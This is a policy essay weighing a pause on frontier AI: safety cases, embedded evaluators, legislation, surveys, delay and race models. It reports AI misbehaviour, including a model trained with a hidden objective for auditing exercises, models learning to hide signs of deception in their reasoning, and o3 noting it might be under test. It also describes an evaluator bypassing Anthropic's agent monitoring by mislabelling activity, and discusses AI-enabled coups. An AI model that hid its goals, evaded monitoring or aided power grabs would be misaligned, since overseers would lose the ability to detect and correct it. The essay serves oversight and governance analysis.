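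Sam Altman's answer is partly to make the safety case earlier. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, he says that older company policies focused on releasing finished models, and that OpenAI now writes "explicit safety cases" before training runs that it expects to increase capability significantly. This would catch some dangers before a model existed. A regulator could deal with theft the same way, by requiring each safety case to cover security.

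Amodei would not rely on safety cases alone. Risk assessment is one of five principles in his outline for legislation, alongside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI-driven research, and pacing in general. If auditors accepted a poor safety case, the speed limits would still apply. In his September essay, he wanted the embedded evaluators to help assess how a company trains its models as well as the finished models. Evaluators who work inside a company should be harder to mislead than auditors who receive a polished document.

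Critics say the science is immature, but supporters reply that waiting for a perfect method would leave companies with no standard. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from October, proposes agreeing on safeguards now, even if they are imperfect, and strengthening them as capabilities grow.

That is a good reason to require safety cases but a weaker reason to trust them. A flawed safety case can still expose a gap in a company's security or show that nobody ran an important test. The danger Westover describes arises when a company can treat a flawed case as permission to go at full speed. For now, a regulator could stop a project over a bad safety case but keep the general limits on speed even when a case looks good. Those limits could loosen once the people judging the cases had a record of being right.

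### Is an impossible standard a permanent ban?

Opponents of a pause object that "until it is safe" can mean "never". They are right for the foreseeable future if the standard is proof of safety, which aircraft and nuclear reactors have never had to meet. Anyone who wants a permanent ban should argue for one openly.

The objection is weaker against a limit on risk. If a company cannot show that a reactor design is acceptably safe, regulators do not approve it, however hard the standard is to meet. The company has to improve the design or the evidence. But it can fairly ask the people who set the standard to describe, in advance, results that would satisfy them.

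For hidden misalignment, one such result might come from testing the auditors. In 2025 Anthropic deliberately trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed had less access to the model and its training data. A regulator could require auditors to do well on many such exercises before relying on them. By the rule of three, a perfect score on 20 altered models would show with 95% confidence only that the auditors miss fewer than about 15% of such faults. A perfect score on 300 would lower that limit to 1%. These figures would apply only to faults like the planted ones, so the exercises would have to change as models did.

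Some conditions could also prevent the research needed to meet them. Pachocki points out that progress on alignment and monitoring has been closely tied to progress in AI generally. For example, companies could monitor a model's chain of thought only after they had built models that reasoned in text. A halt that kept safety researchers away from capable models might therefore last much longer than its supporters intended.

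A regulator could avoid some of this by setting different standards for different uses. Studying a model on a sealed network requires strong containment, but much less confidence in the model's goals than letting it run a company's research. A company that could not yet justify letting a model run its research might still be allowed to study the model on a sealed network, and could use that work to collect the missing evidence.

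## What public oversight would have to exist before development continues?

Even if auditors agreed that a new model would not escape or sabotage anyone's work, that would not settle who should control it. The better a model follows instructions, the more it matters who gives them. An obedient model could help a chief executive spy on critics, or help a president carry out orders a court had forbidden.

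People trying to seize power have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, some of whom refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI able to do these jobs would weaken that check. Better alignment could worsen this problem, because an aligned model would be more dependable than a reluctant soldier.

A safe model can also do harm while working as intended. If a company uses one to automate a town's main industry, residents may lose their incomes to a system they did not choose and probably cannot refuse. Aguirre's complaint that developers never asked the public therefore applies to safe models too.

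### Conditions that someone could check

"Until governance is solved" is as vague as "until it is safe", so it is more useful when broken into conditions that an outsider could verify.

| Condition | How to check it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent access to evidence | Evaluators can see internal models, records and staff, and can publish what they find | Anthropic and OpenAI allow some access voluntarily |
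| Lawful power to block | A named authority can stop training, internal use or release | The EU can stop release; US officials have used export controls |
| Fair process | The authority publishes its standard, gives written reasons and faces an appeal | The US government kept its voluntary review process confidential |
| Protection against concentrated power | No executive or official can command the strongest models, or decide who may build them, alone | Few rules address this directly |
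| Liability | Victims can sue even if the company followed the rules | Negligence law applies, but a company cannot pay more than it owns |
| Public consent | An elected legislature has voted on the stopping points and set a date to review them | Bills are pending in California |

No country will meet all six conditions perfectly. Access to evidence and the power to block matter most at the start, because no authority could enforce the others without them.

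### Amodei's outline for legislation

Amodei's November essay covers several of these conditions. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes legislation based on five principles, which Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, summarises:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally. They would disclose serious incidents, but could give sensitive details only to evaluators or regulators.
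2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a training run as well as a release.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with access like an employee's would check that safety practices work as the company describes them.
4. **A speed limit.** Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.
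5. **Pacing.** A qualified agency would hold back models that reached set capabilities without matching safety and security.

In September, Amodei also suggested limiting the computing power companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh notes that the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train, since an agency could stop a model even when nobody saw an imminent danger.

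Critics who want to go further doubt that these principles are enough. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement.

### State laws and liability

A federal law can override (preempt) state laws. Amodei wants any federal AI law to be "primarily" a floor, with states free to set stricter rules in most areas. In 2025 he publicly opposed an attempt to block state rules without replacing them with a federal law.

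Others in Washington want more preemption. A draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Londono (2026) goes further in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, and argues that a federal framework must replace state laws because a patchwork would be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

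A company operating in 50 states would find one set of rules cheaper. But a federal law can cancel state laws the day it takes effect, whereas a new agency needs years to hire staff and develop tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds this imbalance in an OpenAI proposal, which specifies how federal law would override state law in far more detail than the thresholds, measurements and assessors the rest of the scheme needs. Congress could avoid a gap in oversight by letting state rules lapse only once the federal replacement was working. As another compromise, Mowshowitz suggests letting federal law override the states on matters such as deepfakes and child safety, but not on frontier models.

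Amodei wants AI companies to pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and he wants courts to divide responsibility according to fault. If an agent did $2 billion of damage and a court found the lab 70% at fault and a cloud provider 30%, the lab would owe $1.4 billion and the provider $600 million. Under his proposal, complying with AI regulations would not exempt a company from liability. He also thinks liability cannot ensure safety without regulation.

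If nobody had been careless, however, the victims in this example would recover nothing. American courts usually apply a stricter rule to exceptionally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and make the company pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. People who believe frontier training is exceptionally dangerous have a good argument for treating it the same way.

### What embedded evaluators do

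Most outside evaluators have tested models remotely, often shortly before release. Embedded evaluators work inside the company, where, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy it, and question staff directly.

This access matters because a model's behaviour can change during training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how signs of deception can increase and then disappear as a model learns to word its reasoning innocently. An evaluator who saw only the finished model could miss them. In one training run of OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%.

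Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for deception and hopes to do more of this work, so it stands to gain from this conclusion. But the argument is sound, because one of the models in the attack was never meant for release.

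In the first trial, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. The employee found that changing a single software setting mislabelled an agent's activity, which let it bypass the monitoring entirely. METR considered the flaw far from obvious to anyone who did not know Anthropic's systems, so a remote tester would probably have missed it.

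The second trial was the six days METR and Redwood Research spent at OpenAI. Both trials were too small and short to show that a company was safe in general, but the first did show that outsiders can find serious faults before an accident.

Longer arrangements began in October, when six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can remove sensitive details but cannot veto their conclusions. In return, METR may disclose that Anthropic has made redactions and whether METR's findings depend on the missing evidence, so readers of its November assessment knew how much had been withheld.

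On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-like access Altman promised in September.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. A company could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings. Evaluators would take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board and, as the system matured, to a government body. They also mention contracts that would let a company withdraw before evaluators published their findings. Such contracts might persuade a nervous company to take part, but would defeat much of the purpose because the company could leave when the findings were worst.

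### Bank examiners have more power

Amodei cites banking as a precedent because government examiners work inside large banks, but much of those examiners' effectiveness comes from enforcement powers that his comparison leaves out. In 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report, the banking law expert Julie Andersen Hill explains that bank supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or replace its managers, and in extreme cases can close it. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's September proposal could investigate and publish, but could not stop a training run.

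Hill thinks evaluators look much like an internal compliance department if the AI company chooses them, controls what they see and can ignore their findings. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, confirms that evaluators have no veto. He says they can still force a company to make an informed decision, because managers can no longer claim that nobody told them about a risk.

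Amodei's November outline partly answers Hill by giving the government the power to block. Evaluators would then be like safety inspectors who report to an authority that can act, provided they can send it their reports without the company's permission.

### Can evaluators stay independent?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to an accountant's standards of independence.

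This criticism is fair, because very few people know how to do this work, and many of them have friends or former colleagues at the labs. But METR has published findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic, such as the one about the company's early-warning threshold in METR's review of its August risk report. METR's independence will be tested when a report threatens to delay an important model.

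Funding creates a more obvious conflict of interest. Accenture, a consulting company, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly and that Accenture is already its largest customer for Claude Code, a programming tool. Anthropic admits that shared or government funding would be better, but says neither exists yet.

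Anthropic's June proposal would have required an evaluator with no financial ties to the developer, as The Decoder reported. Accenture seems unlikely to meet that standard. The proposal also included a system for rating and assigning evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) repeats that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

A government could break this dependence by charging each large AI company a fee and paying the evaluators itself. A fee of 0.5% on a $20 billion research budget would raise $100 million a year. The company should also have no power to dismiss an evaluator. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised, which gives them less reason to be lenient in the hope of a job. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar waiting period for AI evaluators, mainly to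 stop them from taking secrets to competitors, but it should also cover jobs at the company they evaluated.

Oversight would also have to require someone to act on independent evaluators' findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer, which would at least make a bad result harder for the company to ignore.

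### Blocking a model without a fair process

The US government has delayed models informally as well as through export controls. Before Anthropic released Mythos to the public, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the company had agreed to wait "until our officials have figured everything out", according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*. The public could not have known what officials needed to figure out or when they had finished.

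The June export-control order was more abrupt. According to an account quoted by GARP, an association of risk managers, it barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so the company had to disable the models. Officials may have had a good reason, but a company cannot show that it has met a standard they have not published.

A fair process can also be fast. A law could let an emergency order take effect immediately but lapse after 30 days unless an independent panel confirmed it. The agency would publish its reasons, with sensitive details removed, and the company could appeal to a court. If the company wants to publish the model for anyone to download, the order should normally remain in force during the appeal, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. A delay to an ordinary commercial release is easier to reverse.

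### When the regulator is the danger

An agency that can stop dangerous models could also block a harmless one made by the president's critics, approve an ally's model on weak evidence, or demand that a company change its chatbot's political answers. Even honest officials may come to share the assumptions of the companies they supervise. Hill notes that people often accuse bank supervisors of this after a crisis.

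A single national or international AGI project would concentrate power further, because whoever ran it would control the most capable AI. Outsiders might also have no comparable model against which to check the project's claims. But a single project could end the race among its members and leave fewer sites to protect. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively concluded in 2024 that merging Western AGI projects into one would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power.

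Several safeguards would limit these dangers without leaving the companies unsupervised:

- Congress could list the risks that justify blocking a model, and exclude its political opinions.
- The agency could license several evaluators, so that no single organisation's view decided a case.
- States could keep their own safety laws, as Amodei proposes, so that a captured federal agency would not be the only protection.
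- Developers could train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and outsiders could check for hidden loyalties, as *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends.

The grounds for stopping a model should be narrower than the grounds for inspecting it. An unnecessary inspection takes some time and risks leaking secrets, but an unjustified ban can destroy a company or silence an opponent. With narrow grounds, officials might lack the power to act on a danger Congress had not foreseen. A temporary emergency order would fill some of that gap.

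### Has the public agreed?

Surveys can show whether a legislature has public support, but they don't amount to the public's consent. The results below come from the polling companies YouGov and Gallup, the Pew Research Center, the Future of Life Institute, and the survey of AI researchers led by Katja Grace.

| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | More than 20,000 US adults | Support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development" | 69% support, 13% oppose |
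| Grace and colleagues, late 2023 | AI researchers | Which pace of AI progress over five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future | 35% slower, 27% current pace, 38% faster |
| Pew, August to October 2024 | 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts | Whether they worry more that government will go too far in regulating AI or not far enough | Not far enough: 58% of adults, 56% of experts |
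| Gallup, spring 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it quickly with fewer rules | 80% keep the rules, 9% develop quickly |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, developers should build superhuman AI | 64% not until proven safe and controllable, or never |

Before asking its question, YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter warning of "profound risks", without mentioning any objections. That spring, Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked about the same pause in different words and found 51% in favour and 25% against. The samples also differed, but the wording probably explains some of the gap between the two polls' results.

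Gallup's respondents accepted safety rules even if they slowed progress, but this does not mean they wanted development to stop. The Future of Life Institute counted people who would wait for proof of safety together with people who would never allow superhuman AI, although the two groups would want different laws.

Experts' answers depend just as much on the question. In a small 2023 survey cited by Alaga and Schuett, almost all the experts agreed that labs should pause in response to sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Yet when Grace and colleagues asked a much larger group that year about the general pace of AI, slightly more wanted it faster than slower. The two answers can be consistent, because someone who likes rapid progress may still want to stop for a specific danger.

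The surveys are better evidence of public support for fairly strong safety rules than for any particular stopping point. They predate the events of 2026, which may have changed people's minds, and most covered only Americans, who make up about 4% of the people a global catastrophe could harm. A better test of consent would describe an actual bill, including what it would cost and how the halt would end, and present arguments from both sides.

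## Would slowing down make AI safer?

Even if governments could enforce a slowdown on every developer, it would reduce the danger only if people used the extra time to make later AI safer.

Security is probably the quickest to improve. OpenAI, for example, moved its training offline in about four weeks. Defences outside the labs take longer, because thousands of hospitals, power companies and software makers have to fix their own systems. A new regulator may need years to hire people who can judge an AI company's evidence. Alignment research is the hardest to predict, since researchers might learn to detect hidden goals within a year or still not know how after ten.

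Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak for a pause to have been useful, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, and that it would give the public time to deliberate. His argument about 2023 is stronger for alignment research than for building institutions, because governments could have started training evaluators then, however weak the models were.

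Whether a year or two is enough, which Lifland doubts, depends on how fast safety improves.

### A simple model of delay

Suppose that building a powerful AI system today would carry a probability *p* of catastrophe, and that safety work lowers this risk at a steady rate *r*. After a delay of *T* years, the risk is *p e*^(−*rT*). Each year of waiting also costs a share *c* of the value at stake, for example through later cures. The total expected loss is

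*L*(*T*) = *p e*^(−*rT*) + *cT*

Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year removes more risk than it costs. The best delay comes when the two are equal:

*r p e*^(−*rT*) = *c*, so *T* = (1/*r*) ln(*rp*/*c*)

If *rp* is no greater than *c*, the best delay is zero. The table uses a starting risk of 20% and a cost of 1% a year.

| *r* | Fall in risk each year | Best delay | Remaining risk | Total expected loss |
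|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | None | 20% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 6.9 years | 10% | 17% |
| 0.3 | 26% | 6.0 years | 3.3% | 9.3% |
| 1 | 63% | 3.0 years | 1% | 4% |

When *r* is 0.05, the first year of waiting removes about one percentage point of risk, which only offsets the loss from waiting that year, so there is no reason to wait. When safety improves very quickly, a short delay is enough, and the longest delays are warranted at rates between these two.

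Amodei's delay of a year or two would "greatly reduce" the risk only if safety work removed roughly half of it or more each year, as it does near the bottom of the table. Two years would cut a 20% risk to 16% if *r* were 0.1, to 11% if it were 0.3 and to under 3% if it were 1. Nobody has measured *r*, and it probably would not stay constant.

### Who bears the cost of waiting?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that waiting has a serious downside, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might save many of them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. Launching it immediately would then raise their life expectancy unless the chance that it killed everyone was above about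 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If it added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk by this measure would be 33%.

Those figures compare launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for delay, his formula works much like the simple model above. He finds that if the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about eight months. If the risk halves each year instead, the best wait is 2.6 years. With the 10% decline, the best wait is also 2.6 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before, but it drops to zero if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good.

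The eight-month figure also assumes that people have a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which Bostrom derives from 40 years of remaining life. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.76% of the world's population a year, because most people are far from old age. Putting that rate into his formula lengthens the wait to about 11 years. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, since people's risk of dying would rise as they aged, but it would still be years.

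Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, considers humanity's survival instead, using an illustrative background extinction risk of 0.1% a year. If that risk is the only drawback of waiting and AI risk falls by 10% a year, it is best in the simple model to wait until AI risk is about 1%, which takes about 29 years from a starting point of 20%. Bostrom accepts that very long delays can be best for someone who gives weight to future generations.

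He adds that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so giving their interests extra weight shortens the best delay. This is the strongest moral argument against a slowdown. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply that delaying the technology does not mean giving it up, and that rushing would destroy the benefits. That may be true for humanity, but it does not help a patient with six months to live. Existing models would still be available for medicine during a slowdown, though, and many poor people die of diseases that doctors can already treat. A government could help them sooner and more safely by paying for those treatments.

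In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom himself says his analysis does not imply any particular policy, but it does show that delay harms some people, and that people who agree about the risk can still disagree by decades about how long to wait.

### Is a slower economy safer?

The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be disastrous. They assume that society learns about the danger over time and that some industries cannot give up the technology once they depend on it. In their example, the chance of a disaster is 20%, and it would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using the technology at that point could not switch back.

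Every year without a disaster makes one less likely. After 20 such years, the chance has fallen from 20% to about 8%, and more industries should adopt the technology. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8. The better technology should spread more slowly because, in this model, the damage grows with the technology's power. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less by comparison.

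If the possible damage is small compared with the benefits, the result reverses and faster growth justifies faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns just as much by waiting as by using the technology, though they acknowledge that early trials could be worthwhile if use teaches people more. Their model is about adoption, so it supports a gradual rollout to businesses better than it supports a limit on research. A cap that moves computing power from research to customers would slow the development of new AI models but spread existing ones faster, which is almost the opposite of a gradual rollout.

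Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) makes the best general argument for speed. If the world is already in a dangerous period, slower progress may keep it there longer. Suppose today's technologies create a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year until better ones make the world safe. If the dangerous period lasts 100 years, the total risk is about 39%. If faster progress cuts that period to 50 years, the total risk is 22%. Growth can also help because richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety.

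Both parts of the argument hold only if there is a safer future that faster progress would reach sooner, and if protective technologies advance along with dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protection improves on a fixed schedule while everything else accelerates, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. A race in which AI capabilities outpace alignment is closer to that example than to balanced growth.

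The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the safest growth rate is usually above zero and may be high. That is a good reason not to halt technology in general, but it does not rule out slowing one dangerous part of it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) discusses this option (differential technological development). For example, an aligned superintelligence might protect people from engineered diseases, but governments could also reduce that risk by slowing dangerous work in biology while researchers spent longer on alignment.

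### More time, or more safety research?

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model much closer to the current proposals in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). In the model, a lab starts with 50% of its computing power in capabilities research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. It takes 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. At full speed, the chance of losing control along the way is 75%, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project.

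Gan distinguishes state risk, which builds up every month that a capable model is in use, from step risk, which comes from each advance to a stronger model, however quickly it happens. Slowing down adds months of state risk and leaves step risk unchanged, so a slower lab would be more dangerous if nobody learned anything about safety in the meantime.

The model's main result is that a lab can make catastrophe much less likely without slowing down. If it moves computing from customers to safety research, especially early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months. For the same loss to customers, the best plan Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point.

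A 51% chance of catastrophe is still terrible. The companion paper, Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, estimates the safety work needed to keep the risk at roughly 1% a month. Without further safety work, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the risk almost six times. With all the lab's computing devoted to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of at least 17 months. If safety got only the original 5% of computing, each halving would take about eight months, for a total of nearly four years.

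In this scenario, a year or two could be enough, but only with a drastic shift towards safety research. The lab has 30 months, its usual 18 plus a permitted delay of 12. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

Gan says that nobody has measured this productivity. He chose a value that makes a 12-month pause cut the risk from 75% to 40%, based on another of the AI Futures Project's judgments. His results therefore cannot show that a pause works, because he assumed how effective it would be. They do give a reason to ask how much of the computing power freed by any slowdown will go to safety.

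### What happens when the pause ends?

If companies keep buying chips and publishing ideas during a pause, they can advance much faster when it ends. People often call this accumulated potential an overhang.

Gan's equations give a sense of how much lost time a lab could make up after a pause. He assumes that a lab's computing power doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of the computing power used. After a year's pause, the lab has four times as much computing power and can do research twice as fast. If it then returns to its usual allocation of computing power, progress that would have taken 18 months without the pause takes only about 11, so the 12-month pause delays the end point by about five months.

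The same growth could make the lab safer if a rule held it to its old pace. Starting a year late, it would need only an eighth of its computing for capabilities research, instead of half, and could use the rest for safety. A pause should therefore end with a slowly rising limit on research computing rather than a return to business as usual.

It is unclear how dangerous a jump would be. In Gan's model, step risk depends on how far capabilities advance, not how fast, so a jump does no extra harm. In a passage quoted by 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow that risk may rise more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, which would make faster progress more dangerous. Carlsmith worries that a sudden release of accumulated progress could harm a society that had not adapted to it.

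Suppose a jump after a two-year pause raises the remaining risk by half. In the simple model, if *r* is 0.3, the pause cuts a 20% risk to 11% and the jump raises it to about 16%, so the pause still helped. If *r* is 0.1, the pause cuts the risk only to 16% and the jump raises it to 25%, so people would have been safer without the pause.

Better algorithms are harder to restrict than chips, because a few researchers with a modest computer may be able to develop them. In Bostrom's extreme case, a pause lasts until people can run superintelligence on ordinary consumer hardware, when nobody could control it. A very long halt would have to cover some research as well as large training runs, or it would become harder to enforce every year.

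### Does safety research need frontier models?

Opponents of a pause often argue that researchers cannot make a system safe before it exists. Pachocki's point that alignment and monitoring have advanced along with AI supports this argument. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once researchers have the real system, because they could study it directly and use it to help with the research. He expects safety to improve very quickly for weeks or months, then fairly quickly for about another year, until the easiest problems are solved.

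He therefore recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In several of his scenarios, even speeding up the first stage is worthwhile because it brings the safety windfall sooner. He assumes the lengths of these stages, though, and no one has observed a safety windfall from AGI.

In Gan's main model, by contrast, a lab should do more of its safety research at the start, because what it learns early protects people from every later AI system. This result depends on early lessons still applying to much more capable systems. If they mostly do not, a later pause is better, but it cannot undo the risk the lab has already taken to reach that point.

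The objection was much stronger in 2023. During a pause on training new models, researchers could still work on today's models, which leave plenty to study. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, had far more material than they could read themselves.

Researchers may eventually learn all they can from current models, and a longer pause would then achieve little. That is an argument for letting developers build a few stronger models under tight containment, not for lifting the pause for the whole industry. Waiting for the most informative models is also risky, because a model capable enough to reveal the hardest problems may also be able to hide them.

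### Would investment return?

A slowdown could scare off investors, and some of their money might not come back. Bostrom also warns that a pause could cause a recession, or that a short pause could become a permanent ban if politicians kept finding reasons to extend it. A pause that came too early could make people less willing to accept another when it mattered.

The financial danger of a pause depends on what companies may still do during it. Gan notes that one frontier lab buys most of its computing under commitments that last several years, so it would have to keep paying. It could cover some of the cost by using the chips to serve customers. A rule that left the chips idle would do much more financial damage.

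Critics of slowing down cannot count both lost investment and an overhang as dangers at full strength. If investors leave, companies buy fewer chips, so there is less potential for a sudden jump in capabilities later. If companies keep buying chips, the investment has not disappeared. New ideas could still accumulate in either case, so some potential for a jump would remain.

A permanent loss would matter a great deal even if it were unlikely. If any pause carried a 10% chance of losing all the benefits of advanced AI for good, it would add about 10 percentage points to the expected loss, however long the pause lasted. With *r* at 0.3, the best delay would have an expected loss of 19.3%, barely better than the 20% from going ahead immediately. With *r* at 0.1, the pause would no longer be worthwhile. Supporters of a slowdown therefore have a strong reason to set an end date, after which the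 pause continues only if legislators vote to renew it.

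## Can one company or country stop while others continue?

A pause does the most good if every developer joins it. If one lab stops alone, a less careful rival may build the same system a few months later, and the lab that stopped will have given up money and influence for little gain in safety. Countries have the same problem, and there is no court above them to enforce a deal.

### The race as a game

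Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 100, and a catastrophe would leave both with nothing. If both hold back, they split the prize and the risk of catastrophe is 5%. If only one races, it takes 90 and leaves 10 for the other, and the risk is 20%. If both race, they split the prize and the risk is 30%. The table shows the expected payoffs, with Lab A's first.

| | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
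|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | 47.5, 47.5 | 8, 72 |
| **Lab A races** | 72, 8 | 35, 35 |

Lab A expects more from racing whether Lab B stops (72 instead of 47.5) or races (35 instead of 8). The same is true for Lab B, so both race and expect 35, although each could have expected 47.5 if both had stopped. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If racing is dangerous enough, a lab does better to hold back as long as its rival does too. In this example, a lone racer running a 50% risk would have an expected payoff of 45, less than it would get by holding back. Holding back becomes the better choice at a risk of about 47%, or 25% if each lab counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100 rather than just a missed prize. The labs then mainly need assurance that the other has stopped, whereas at lower risks they also need penalties. How hard an agreement is to reach therefore depends partly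 on how dangerous the negotiators think AI is.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race to build AI in which each team chooses how careful to be. Each team has a capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so being more careful slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

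Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team could overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. It has no reason to overtake as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, so *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the chance of disaster is 70%. If *e* is 0.5, the chance falls to 40%, and if *e* is 0.3, the leader can choose the maximum safety level.

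Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they shrink the typical lead. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two teams is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. Under complete enmity, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities. This is a problem for anyone who wants labs to publish test results. Information about whether a rival is keeping a promise could still help, but their model doesn't include promises. It also assumes a single race with a single winner, whereas real labs release many AI models and can react to one another.

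### When stopping alone still helps

A developer with a comfortable lead can slow down without falling behind, as long as the total delay is no longer than the lead, however the slowdown is spread out. If a lab seven months ahead works at half speed while its rival continues as before, the rival draws level after 14 months, when the lab is seven months behind its old schedule. A complete stop would allow the same seven-month delay, but the rival would catch up after seven months instead of 14.

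Restraint also helps if rivals copy it. Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic's good practices spread because they attract staff. When a particular practice leads new recruits to choose Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

In 2026, OpenAI brought in embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic did, but Anthropic did not copy OpenAI's training pause in August. Companies will probably be more willing to copy a practice that helps them recruit than one that sets their training back by months.

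Westover argues that a pause can also serve as a signal, because stopping now is more convincing than promising to stop later. But rivals must be able to see that the company has stopped. The evidence that Anthropic delayed pretraining is the company's own account, which may not convince OpenAI and is even less likely to convince officials in Beijing.
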